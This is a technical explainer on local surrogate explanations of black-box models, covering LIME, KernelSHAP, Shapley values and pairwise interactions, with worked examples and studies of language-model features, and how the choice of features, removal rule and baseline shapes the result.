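# Explaining pairwise feature interactions in black-box models with local surrogate regression

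## Background: explaining one prediction by removing parts of the input

A black-box model is a machine-learning model that an analyst can query for a numerical output but whose computation is either secret or too large to follow. A common way to explain one of its predictions is to remove parts of the input, query the model again and record how the output changes. Most methods use single-feature attribution, which summarizes these changes as one score per part. Pairwise methods add a score for each pair of parts that measures how much one part's effect depends on whether the other is present. Both kinds of score can come from a local surrogate, a small model that the analyst fits to the black box's outputs on altered versions of the input and interprets in its place.

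Such an explanation is local, meaning that it concerns a single input, such as one loan application or one film review. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter greatly across a dataset and hardly at all for a given input, or the reverse. "Surrogate" here means a simple stand-in that a person can read. Engineers also use the word for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, and that emulator may itself be a black box. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two meanings in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

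Many methods explain a prediction by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) characterises 26 of them by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the results. Pairwise explanation mainly changes the third choice.

### Features, masks and the value function

A feature here is any unit of the input that can be kept or removed, such as a table column, a word or a patch of an image. The model may compute on different units. For example, a text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers, while the explanation refers only to whether each word is present. A mask assigns 1 to each feature that is kept and 0 to each that is removed, so $d$ features allow $2^d$ masks. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are kept. Papers that borrow from game theory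 call $S$ a coalition and the features players.

Take the three-word review "Funny, not bad" and a sentiment model that returns positive numbers for favourable text and negative numbers for unfavourable text. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives these outputs:

| Mask (funny, not, bad) | Words that remain | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
| 100 | funny | 2 |
| 010 | not | −1 |
| 001 | bad | −3 |
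| 110 | funny, not | 1 |
| 101 | funny, bad | −1 |
| 011 | not bad | 2 |
| 111 | funny, not bad | 4 |

Deleting words is one removal rule. Another, such as replacing each removed word with a neutral one, would give a different $v$. An analyst can query every mask when there are three features, but thirty features have more than a billion masks, so practical methods query a sample.

### LIME: a weighted linear regression on masks

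Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs nothing from the model except its outputs. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2021), Mardaoui and Garreau set out what the standard software does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

1. It draws a number between 1 and $d$, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it repeats this 5,000 times.
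2. It queries the model on each shortened text.
3. It gives each mask a weight that falls as the mask moves away from the full text.
4. It fits a linear regression with the masks as inputs and the model's outputs as targets.

The coefficients of the regression are the explanation. In the notation used here, LIME minimises

$$\sum_{z \in Z} \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(w), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

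Here $Z$ is the sample of masks, $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ stays, $v(z)$ is the output on mask $z$, and $w_i$ is the score of feature $i$. $D(z)$ is the distance between the mask and the full input, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with that distance. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper it caps the number of features with non-zero scores, while the default text software uses a mild ridge penalty, which pulls all scores towards zero.

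For a three-word text, the default settings give a weight of about 0.76 to a mask with one deletion, 0.24 to a mask with two, and almost nothing to the empty text. The regression, applied to the table above with a large sample, returns scores of roughly 0.9 for "funny", 2.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", which would make "bad" a mildly favourable word.

"Bad" lowers the output by 3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 3 when "not" is present. A linear surrogate gives "bad" a single coefficient for both cases, so its value depends on which masks carry the most weight. If the analyst narrows the bandwidth until only the full review and the three single deletions count, the scores become 2, 5 and 3. Mardaoui and Garreau found real cases of this dependence. In one text, the coefficient of "came" went from negative to positive as they widened the bandwidth, and they knew of no principled way to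 choose the bandwidth. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

The other main way of scoring features comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a joint payoff should divide it. His answer was to let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all orders of arrival. With features as players and $N$ as the full set, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

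$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) recount in *shapiq* that this scoring rule is the only one that meets four conditions together. The scores add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of each game's scores.

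In the example, "funny" contributes 2 regardless of the order in which the words are added. "Not" contributes −1 if it is added before "bad" and 5 if it is added after, so its average is 2. "Bad" contributes −3 or 3, so its average is 0. The scores sum to 4, as they must, but "bad" gets the same score as a word that has no effect on the model, and "funny" and "not" get equal scores although they work in quite different ways.

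The formula requires all $2^d$ outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way to estimate the same values by regression. They kept LIME's linear surrogate, dropped the complexity penalty and replaced the distance-based weights, which they described as heuristic, with weights that follow from Shapley's conditions. Their method, KernelSHAP, minimises

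$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

subject to $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$. The two constraints stand in for infinite weights on the empty and the full mask. When the sum covers every mask, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice the analyst draws masks from some distribution $p$ and multiplies each squared error by $\mu(S)/p(S)$, which corrects for the uneven drawing, as Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, write it.

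LIME gives the most weight to masks near the full input, whereas $\mu$ is symmetric and gives the most weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine gets seventy times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The surrogate is still linear, so it cannot fit the model in the review example. It predicts the output exactly on the four masks that keep both or neither of "not" and "bad", and overshoots by 3 on the four that keep only one of them.

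The two papers are now mainly of historical interest as the source of this template. Shapley values were already being used to explain predictions by 2009, in a method that trained a separate model for each set of features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (late 2016) noted that LIME's published examples approximate Shapley-type values under a different weighting, and the 2017 paper turned that observation into a theorem and an algorithm. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, and many of them proposed fixes. Recurring complaints in the survey include explanations that change between runs and surrogates too simple for the model they describe. KernelSHAP is still widely used, although newer estimators such as PolySHAP replace its linear fit with a richer one.

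### Pairwise interactions and the Möbius expansion

The failure in the example has a precise form. For features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other features that stay in place, the second difference is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The two features interact if this quantity is not zero for some $S$. It is positive when the presence of one feature increases what the other adds, and negative when it decreases what the other adds (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*). Muschalik and colleagues call the positive case synergy and the negative case redundancy. With "funny" absent, the second difference for "not" and "bad" is $2 - (-1) - (-3) + 0 = 6$, and it is also 6 with "funny" present. The second difference for "funny" and either of the other words is zero, so their effects add.

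Any value function splits into a sum of such joint effects, without approximation. There is exactly one set of numbers $m(T)$, the Möbius coefficients, for which

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad \text{namely} \qquad m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For two features the coefficients are

- $m(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$
- $m(\{1\}) = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$
- $m(\{2\}) = v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)$
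- $m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$

Adding the four lines cancels everything except $v(\{1,2\})$. The last coefficient is the second difference when no other features are present. It is the part of the output that appears only when both features are kept. In the review, the coefficients are 2 for "funny", −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 6 for "not" with "bad". All others are zero, so these four coefficients reproduce all eight outputs.

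The expansion also shows how the Shapley scores include the interaction. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) expresses a feature's Shapley value as the sum of every Möbius coefficient that involves it, each divided by the number of features in the term. The interaction coefficient of 6 therefore adds 3 to the score for "not" and 3 to the score for "bad", where it cancels the −3 that "bad" contributes alone.

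With more than two features, a pair's second difference can depend on which other features are present, because it also includes the coefficients of larger sets that contain the pair. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case: a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If random bits replace the removed inputs, the average output is 1/2 unless all three inputs are kept, so every pairwise Möbius coefficient is zero. But when the third input is kept, the second difference of the other two is 1/2 or −1/2. An interaction index combines a pair's second differences across these contexts into one number, and different indices combine them differently.

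### Interaction in the model, interaction in the world, and correlation

A second difference shows whether two features interact in the model under a given removal rule, but not whether the quantities they represent interact in the world. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained boosted decision trees on twenty random features and a target unrelated to any of them. The trees overfitted, and averaged Shapley scores correctly showed which features they used, although none helped to predict new data. Interactions in such a model would also be real properties of the model, but they would not be evidence of interactions in the world. A model can also miss an interaction that does exist. For example, a linear model of house prices contains no interaction between latitude and longitude, even if prices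 depend heavily on exact location.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon behind the data. They argue that even methods suited to learning about the phenomenon reveal only associations unless the analyst adds causal assumptions.

Correlation between inputs differs from interaction. Two features are correlated if their values tend to move together in the data, regardless of how the model uses them. If fixed values replace missing features, a model that adds two correlated features has no interaction between them. Under other removal rules, correlation alone can produce a nonzero second difference. Suppose a model returns its first input and ignores its second, both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal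 1 in the case being explained. If the rule replaces a missing input with its expected value given the remaining one, then $v$ is 0 with neither input, 1 with the first, 0.8 with the second and 1 with both. The second difference is −0.8, even though the model never uses the second input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the corresponding problem for Shapley values as a choice that depends on the purpose of the explanation.

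The two effects can also cancel each other out. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study how well features predict a target across a population, so their value function is the share of the target's variance that a set of features explains. They compare two data sources of the form $Y = X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$, where both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1. The first has $c = 0$ and uncorrelated inputs, while the second has $c = \sqrt{6}$ and a correlation of 0.5. In both, each input alone explains half the variance and the pair explains all of it, so the second difference is zero. In the second source, the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the overlap between the correlated inputs, so an analyst who sees only these values cannot distinguish the two sources.

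## Deciding whether single-feature scores are enough

Pairwise terms require extra model queries and make an explanation longer, so an analyst needs a way to tell when single-feature scores already describe the prediction well. Four functions of two features show what such scores can leave out. Each function outputs 0 when both features are missing.

| Function | $v$(first only) | $v$(second only) | $v$(both) | Shapley values | Second difference | $R^2$ of linear fit |
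|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 | 2/3 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 2/3 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outputs that a surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average. The last column comes from a least-squares fit that weights all four masks equally.

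The additive function, AND and OR have the same Shapley values, but removing one feature from the full input halves the output of the additive function, reduces the output of AND to 0 and leaves the output of OR at 1. Suppose an output of 1 means that a bank refuses a loan, and the two features are the applicant's high debt and short credit history. Under AND, the applicant can get the loan by fixing either problem, but under OR the applicant must fix both.

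The scores agree because the Shapley value splits each joint effect evenly, as it did for "not" and "bad" in the review. AND has a joint effect of 1, so each feature gets 0.5. In OR, each feature has an effect of 1 on its own and the joint effect is −1, which again leaves 0.5 each. In XOR, each feature also has an effect of 1 on its own, but the joint effect is −2, so both scores are 0. An analyst who kept only the top-scoring features would discard both XOR features, although changing either one always changes the output.

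The same thing happens with numerical inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the inputs are independent and average 0. When all three inputs equal 1, each feature gets a score of 1. But resetting $X_1$ to its average lowers the output by 1, while resetting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ lowers it by 2.

The linear fit in the table is off by a quarter of the second difference at every output. For AND, it predicts −0.25 with neither feature, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with both. It still explains two thirds of the variance, even though neither feature changes the output on its own. A fairly high $R^2$ therefore does not rule out a strong interaction.

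### What a linear LIME surrogate does with a joint effect

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients that the default LIME software for tables approaches as the number of samples grows. The software divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. It then draws a random bin for each feature and counts the feature as kept if that bin contains the original value. Each feature is therefore kept with probability 1/4, independently of the others.

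They proved that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. If a model is additive, the coefficient of each feature depends only on that feature's own part of the model. A feature that the model ignores gets exactly 0 in the limit. When the bandwidth is wide, so that all samples count about equally, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \frac{B}{B-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ stays in its bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Big),$$

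where $f$ is the model's output on an altered input and $B$ is the number of bins. The default bandwidth is wide enough for this to hold roughly once there are ten or more features. Now let $f$ be 1 when two particular features both stay in their bins and 0 otherwise. The two averages are 1/4 and 1/16, and each participant gets a coefficient of 1/4.

A theorem from work on images and captions gives the general pattern. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fit a surrogate with single and pairwise terms to masks that keep each feature with probability $q$. They show that an analyst can always collapse this explanation into single scores, where the score of feature $i$ is

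$$e_i + q\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}.$$

$e_i$ is feature $i$'s own term and $e_{ij}$ is its interaction term with feature $j$. The table below shows the results of applying the formula to the four functions.

| Function | Own term | Pair term | Score at $q = 1/2$ | Score at $q = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| XOR | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |

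With four bins, XOR gets the same scores as the additive function. The scores of AND and OR now differ, but this does not help an analyst who sees only the scores, since an additive model could produce any of them. However, if a feature's score changes with $q$, which sets how often the analyst keeps features, the feature takes part in an interaction.

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed text models that output 1 only when all of $k$ particular words are present. In a long text with a wide bandwidth, their results imply a coefficient of about $6/((k+1)(k+2))$ for each of these words, which is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. Other words get small, nonzero coefficients that are inversely proportional to the length of the text. The regression attributes some of the joint effect to these words because the text software first draws how many words to delete, so words tend to stay or disappear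 together.

One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Under the same approximations, the scores are roughly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. These scores correctly identify the three words the model uses, but they don't show that "about" has no effect without "everything". In general, a linear surrogate identifies which features take part in a product but not how they combine. It can miss even those features when single and joint effects cancel, as in XOR.

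A hidden interaction can also produce a score that is wrong for the input being explained. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two features both lie in certain ranges, and the input meets the condition for the first feature but not for the second. Changing the first feature alone leaves the output at 0. If each range fills one bin, LIME still gives the first feature a score of 0.25. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this effect in a decision tree they had fitted to a single bump, where inputs far from the bump got a high score for the coordinate in which they lined up with it. They consider the behaviour undesirable, but note that such alignments are less common when there are many features.

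### The altered trolley problem

Single-feature scores can also suggest a remedy that does not work. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem. In the familiar puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might cause the reader physical strain. The model had to say whether it was true or false that the reader should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

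Kang and colleagues measured how each word affected the model's raw score for the answer "true". SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that this word was misleading the model. But Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Their method, SPEX, searches for a small number of large interactions without testing every combination. It found a negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". When they replaced all four with synonyms, the failures almost disappeared.

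Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The replacement test is good evidence that the four words matter jointly, because it used new wordings and not just the masks from which SPEX had estimated the interaction. However, the test covers only one prompt, and the 2026 article does not describe a comparison in which the researchers replaced four other words. Because the interaction involves four words, the case shows the limits of single-feature scores more directly than the value of pairwise interactions.

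Two simpler examples in *SPEX* do involve pairs. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is favourable only because "never" precedes it. In the other example, a model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. SHAP correctly highlighted the dog and the ball. The interaction scores also showed that the dog and the ball together contributed more than the sum of their separate effects, and that different parts of the dog were partly redundant. The SHAP scores would have been enough for an analyst who only wanted to know which parts of the image influenced the description.

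### How much variation single and pairwise terms explain

For features inside language models, single-feature terms are often nearly enough. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active components, in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets and measured a score such as the model's preference for the correct next word. They fitted surrogates to 256 subsets and tested them on 128 others.

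Ma and colleagues studied six tasks in each of three models, including copying a name and matching a verb to its subject. At the main layer they examined in each model, single-feature terms left a median of about 1.5% to 8% of the variance unexplained. Adding pair terms usually explained well over half of this remainder, but only 28% in a number-comparison task in Gemma-3 4B. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more coefficients, they replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms. The pairwise model ranked unseen subsets better than this control in all 18 combinations of model and task.

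Adding pairwise terms brought a modest practical gain, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers used each surrogate to pick the subset with the highest output, the single-term surrogate's choice fell short of the best by 2.7% of the output range on average, and the pairwise surrogate's choice by 0.5%.

An interaction can be large even when interactions account for a small share of the variance. When each feature is kept with probability 1/2, a feature whose average effect is $a$ contributes $a^2/4$ to the variance, while a pair whose average second difference is $c$ contributes only $c^2/16$. For example, if eight of ten features each add 1 to the output and the other two together add 1 only when both are present, a linear surrogate reaches an $R^2$ of 0.97. An analyst who looks only at the overall fit would not notice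 that the surrogate describes the last two features wrongly.

Interactions also matter more in some parts of a model than in others. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1 8B, single-feature terms left 32% of the variance unexplained in the number-comparison task, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 10%. Ma and colleagues found that interactions usually shrank when they intervened at later layers, where less computation remains. They also found that removing only half of each feature's contribution brought the response closer to additive in eight of nine settings.

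Butler and colleagues found a different pattern when they removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. On a set of history questions, heads in early layers contributed mostly independently, and interactions grew in later layers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they removed different things, but neither supports a general rule about depth.

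When the features are parts of the input, the evidence more often favours including interactions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared a sparse linear surrogate with one that includes interactions on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. Both were tested on 1,000 unseen masks per input. The linear surrogate stopped improving as training masks were added, while the interaction model kept improving. On average, the interaction model was about 15% to 25% more faithful. This gain includes interactions of any order, so it does not show how much pairs alone contribute.

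A model's design can give reason to expect interactions. The models that Baniecki and colleagues explain convert an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and compare them by multiplying matching entries. The effect of an image patch therefore depends on which words are present. In their experiments on two image datasets, explanations that included scores for pairs outperformed those with only single-feature scores.

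*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a much larger gap in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA. The paper perturbs ten rows of the model's internal weights on 256 stretches of the human genome. Adding up the separately measured effects of the rows gave an $R^2$ of −0.02 on unseen combinations, slightly worse than predicting the average. A fitted additive model reached 0.52, and including all 45 pairs raised this to 0.89.

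Adding pairwise terms can also make predictions worse. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions that change a language model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, and tried 1,024 combinations of them. They measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions from 14 subjects. For overall accuracy, pairwise terms cut the unexplained variance on unseen combinations from 64% to 39%. For individual subjects, each with only 100 questions, they increased the unexplained variance in five of the 14, including law, where it rose from 77% to 93%.

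| Setting | Unexplained by single terms | Unexplained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features, number comparison, Llama layer 8 (Ma and colleagues) | 32% | 10% |
| Perturbed weights in DNABERT-2 (*Structure is not mechanism*) | 48% | 11% |
| Steering directions, all subjects (Ma and colleagues) | 64% | 39% |
| Steering directions, law only (Ma and colleagues) | 77% | 93% |

### A procedure for deciding

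An analyst can start with the cheapest explanation and add pairs only if the evidence calls for them.

1. **Fit a linear surrogate and measure its error on unseen masks.** The surrogate should be a regression fitted to the same kind of masks as the test. Shapley values are a poor substitute because they serve a different purpose. For XOR they predict 0 on every mask, which gives an $R^2$ of −1, while the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0. Butler and colleagues likewise note that SHAP scores had an $R^2$ below 0 on long inputs.

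2. **Add more masks and fit again.** If the error falls, the first fit had too few masks. If it levels off well above zero, the surrogate probably lacks terms that the model needs.

3. **Test suspected pairs directly.** Query the full input, the input without the first feature, the input without the second, and the input without both. These four outputs give the pair's second difference with every other feature in place. If the analyst has already queried the full input and every single deletion, each further pair costs only one new query.

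4. **Fit the pairwise surrogate and compare it with the linear one on the same unseen masks.** Repeating the comparison with different splits of the data shows whether the improvement is larger than the noise.

A linear surrogate can fit poorly even when the model has no interactions. When software replaces a feature's value with a range, as tabular LIME does, the surrogate cannot follow changes within that range. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Explaining the Explainer* that the local error of this kind of surrogate generally stays above zero, even when the model is linear. In another analysis, they explained a linear model of ten features using four bins per feature and then five. With five bins, the input fell in the middle bin of every feature, where the feature's average value was about the same as outside the bin, and all the coefficients dropped to nearly zero. The surrogate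 then explained almost nothing about the model, and pairwise terms would not have helped because the model had no interactions.

The four-query test avoids this problem if the analyst uses the same replacement values in all four queries. It covers only one context, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a few other sets of features in place. Choosing pairs by their single-feature scores would miss any XOR pair, but an analyst who knows the subject might think to test one, for instance when a negation stands next to an adjective.

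The Shapley residual is a more comprehensive check that measures how far a feature's actual contributions depart from those of an additive model. According to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), calculating it exactly requires too much compute for a language model that scores a whole vocabulary, so the study uses an approximation based on second differences.

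The number of coefficients in a full pairwise fit rises quickly with the number of features. For 30 features, a linear surrogate needs 31 coefficients, including the intercept, while a surrogate with all pairs needs 466. An image of 196 patches with a 30-word-piece caption has 25,425 pairs. In the experiment with 16 internal features, where the pairwise surrogate had 137 coefficients, its advantage depended on the amount of training data. It ranked unseen subsets better than the linear surrogate in only nine of 18 settings with 160 training subsets, but in all 18 with 224.

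Whether single-feature scores are enough depends on how the explanation will be used. They may be enough if an analyst wants a rough ranking of features and the linear surrogate predicts the model's output well on unseen masks. An analyst who wants to know what would happen if two particular features changed together should test that pair, even when the overall fit is good.

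## Setting up the question: features, removal and output scale

Before fitting a surrogate, an analyst must choose which parts of the input count as features, what replaces a removed feature and which number to record as the output. Each of these choices can create an interaction, erase one or reverse its sign, even for the same model and input.

### What counts as a feature

In the review "Funny, not bad", the words "not" and "bad" have an interaction of 6. If the analyst treats "not bad" as a single feature, only four masks remain. Their outputs are 0 for no words, 2 for "funny", 2 for "not bad" and 4 for the full text, so the second difference is 0. The interaction of 6 is now part of the phrase's effect, which is −1 − 3 + 6 = 2.

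Grouping can also create interactions. The Möbius coefficient of two groups is the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains at least one feature from each group and no feature from outside them. In the parity model of Aghilar and colleagues, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, every pairwise coefficient is zero. Merging two of the inputs gives a coefficient of 1/2 or −1/2 between the merged feature and the third input. Grouping can also change the sign of an interaction. If two features each have a coefficient of −1 with a third, and all three together have a coefficient of 3, merging the first two gives a coefficient of +1 with the third.

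For text, the features are usually either words or tokens, the units that language models work with. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. The two pieces could therefore interact as separate features only in Llama-2-7B. Qin and colleagues used words because they were comparing 50 models.

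Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, chose words for the same reason. When he repeated part of the analysis with tokens, the faithfulness scores of five single-feature methods changed by at most 0.03. He did not test pairwise scores this way, and they may be more sensitive to this choice because splitting a word into tokens creates new pairs.

Removing one part of a text can also change how the model's tokenizer splits the rest. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in the DNA model DNABERT-2. Masking 20 to 50 positions expanded the input by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67, so the measured effect combined the loss of evidence with a change in segmentation. Because this change alters the remaining features, it can produce a second difference between features that the model would otherwise treat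 separately.

Tables written out as text need larger units of removal. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves a patient aged 0. The method therefore treats each column name and its value together as one feature. Ordinary tables need similar care when several columns encode one category, because removing just one of those columns can leave a row with no category or with two.

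The analyst also decides which parts of the input are never removed. In a study of multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues treated the words of the question and its options as features and kept the surrounding template, including labels such as "Answers:", in place. They made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS". When this changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions either reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. These figures cover interactions of every order, but interactions among few words were more stable than interactions among many.

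### Replacing a removed value in a table

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines three removal rules. In the table below, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the values of the kept features, $b$ is a fixed baseline and $X$ is a random row of data.

| Rule | Value function $v(S)$ | What replaces a missing feature |
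|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, b_{-S})$ | A value chosen in advance, such as zero or the average |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | Values from random rows, regardless of the kept features |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Values that fit the kept features |

The background section's example was a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, with both inputs equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The marginal rule finds no interaction in it, unlike the conditional rule:

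| Rule | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Under the conditional rule, the second input gets credit because it helps to predict the first. The second difference is negative because the two inputs carry overlapping information. If the second input were −1 instead of 1, the predicted value of the first would be −0.8, and the second difference would be +0.8. An analyst might then report synergy between the two inputs, even though the model ignores the second.

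Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula. For a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional second difference is $-\rho(\beta_1 x_2 + \beta_2 x_1)$. The baseline and marginal rules always give 0 for such a model. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent.

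When the model does contain an interaction, correlation can hide it. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) analyses the model $X_1 + X_2 + aX_1X_2$ with the same kind of inputs, both equal to 1 in the case being explained. The second difference is $a$ with a baseline of 0, $a(1+\rho)$ under the marginal rule and $a(1-\rho) - 2\rho$ under the conditional rule. For $a = 2$, this gives:

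| Correlation | Baseline of 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.6 | −1.2 |

The conditional rule reduces the interaction to zero at a correlation of 0.5 and reverses its sign at 0.8. The marginal rule inflates the interaction because it draws both inputs from the same row when both are missing, so their correlation raises the average of their product. Drawing each missing feature independently would give an interaction of 2 at every correlation. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated explanations from this independent rule the clearest, although its inputs are even less realistic than the marginal rule's.

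A fixed baseline avoids the effect of correlation, but the result depends on the baseline. In the same model with $a = 2$, the second difference is $2(1-b_1)(1-b_2)$. It is 2 when $b_1 = b_2 = 0$, and −2 when $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 0$. It is 0 whenever either baseline value is 1, because replacing a feature with its own value leaves the input unchanged. For the same reason, replacing image patches with black cannot reveal an interaction involving a patch that is already black.

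### True to the model or true to the data

Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational", and researchers have long disagreed over which to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional rule confuses association with causation and recommended the marginal rule for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland favored the conditional rule for risk management, because the marginal rule queries the model on feature combinations that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further than Janzing and colleagues and concludes that nobody should use the conditional rule with correlated features.

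The objection to unrealistic combinations is especially relevant to pairs. Suppose that two inputs are always equal in the data. A model that computes $x_1x_2$ and one that computes $x_1^2$ then make the same prediction for every real case. With a baseline of 0 and both inputs equal to 1, the second difference is 1 for $x_1x_2$ and 0 for $x_1^2$. The models do differ, but only on inputs that neither will receive in use, and training data could not have favoured one over the other. The conditional rule gives both models the same explanation because it uses only combinations that occur.

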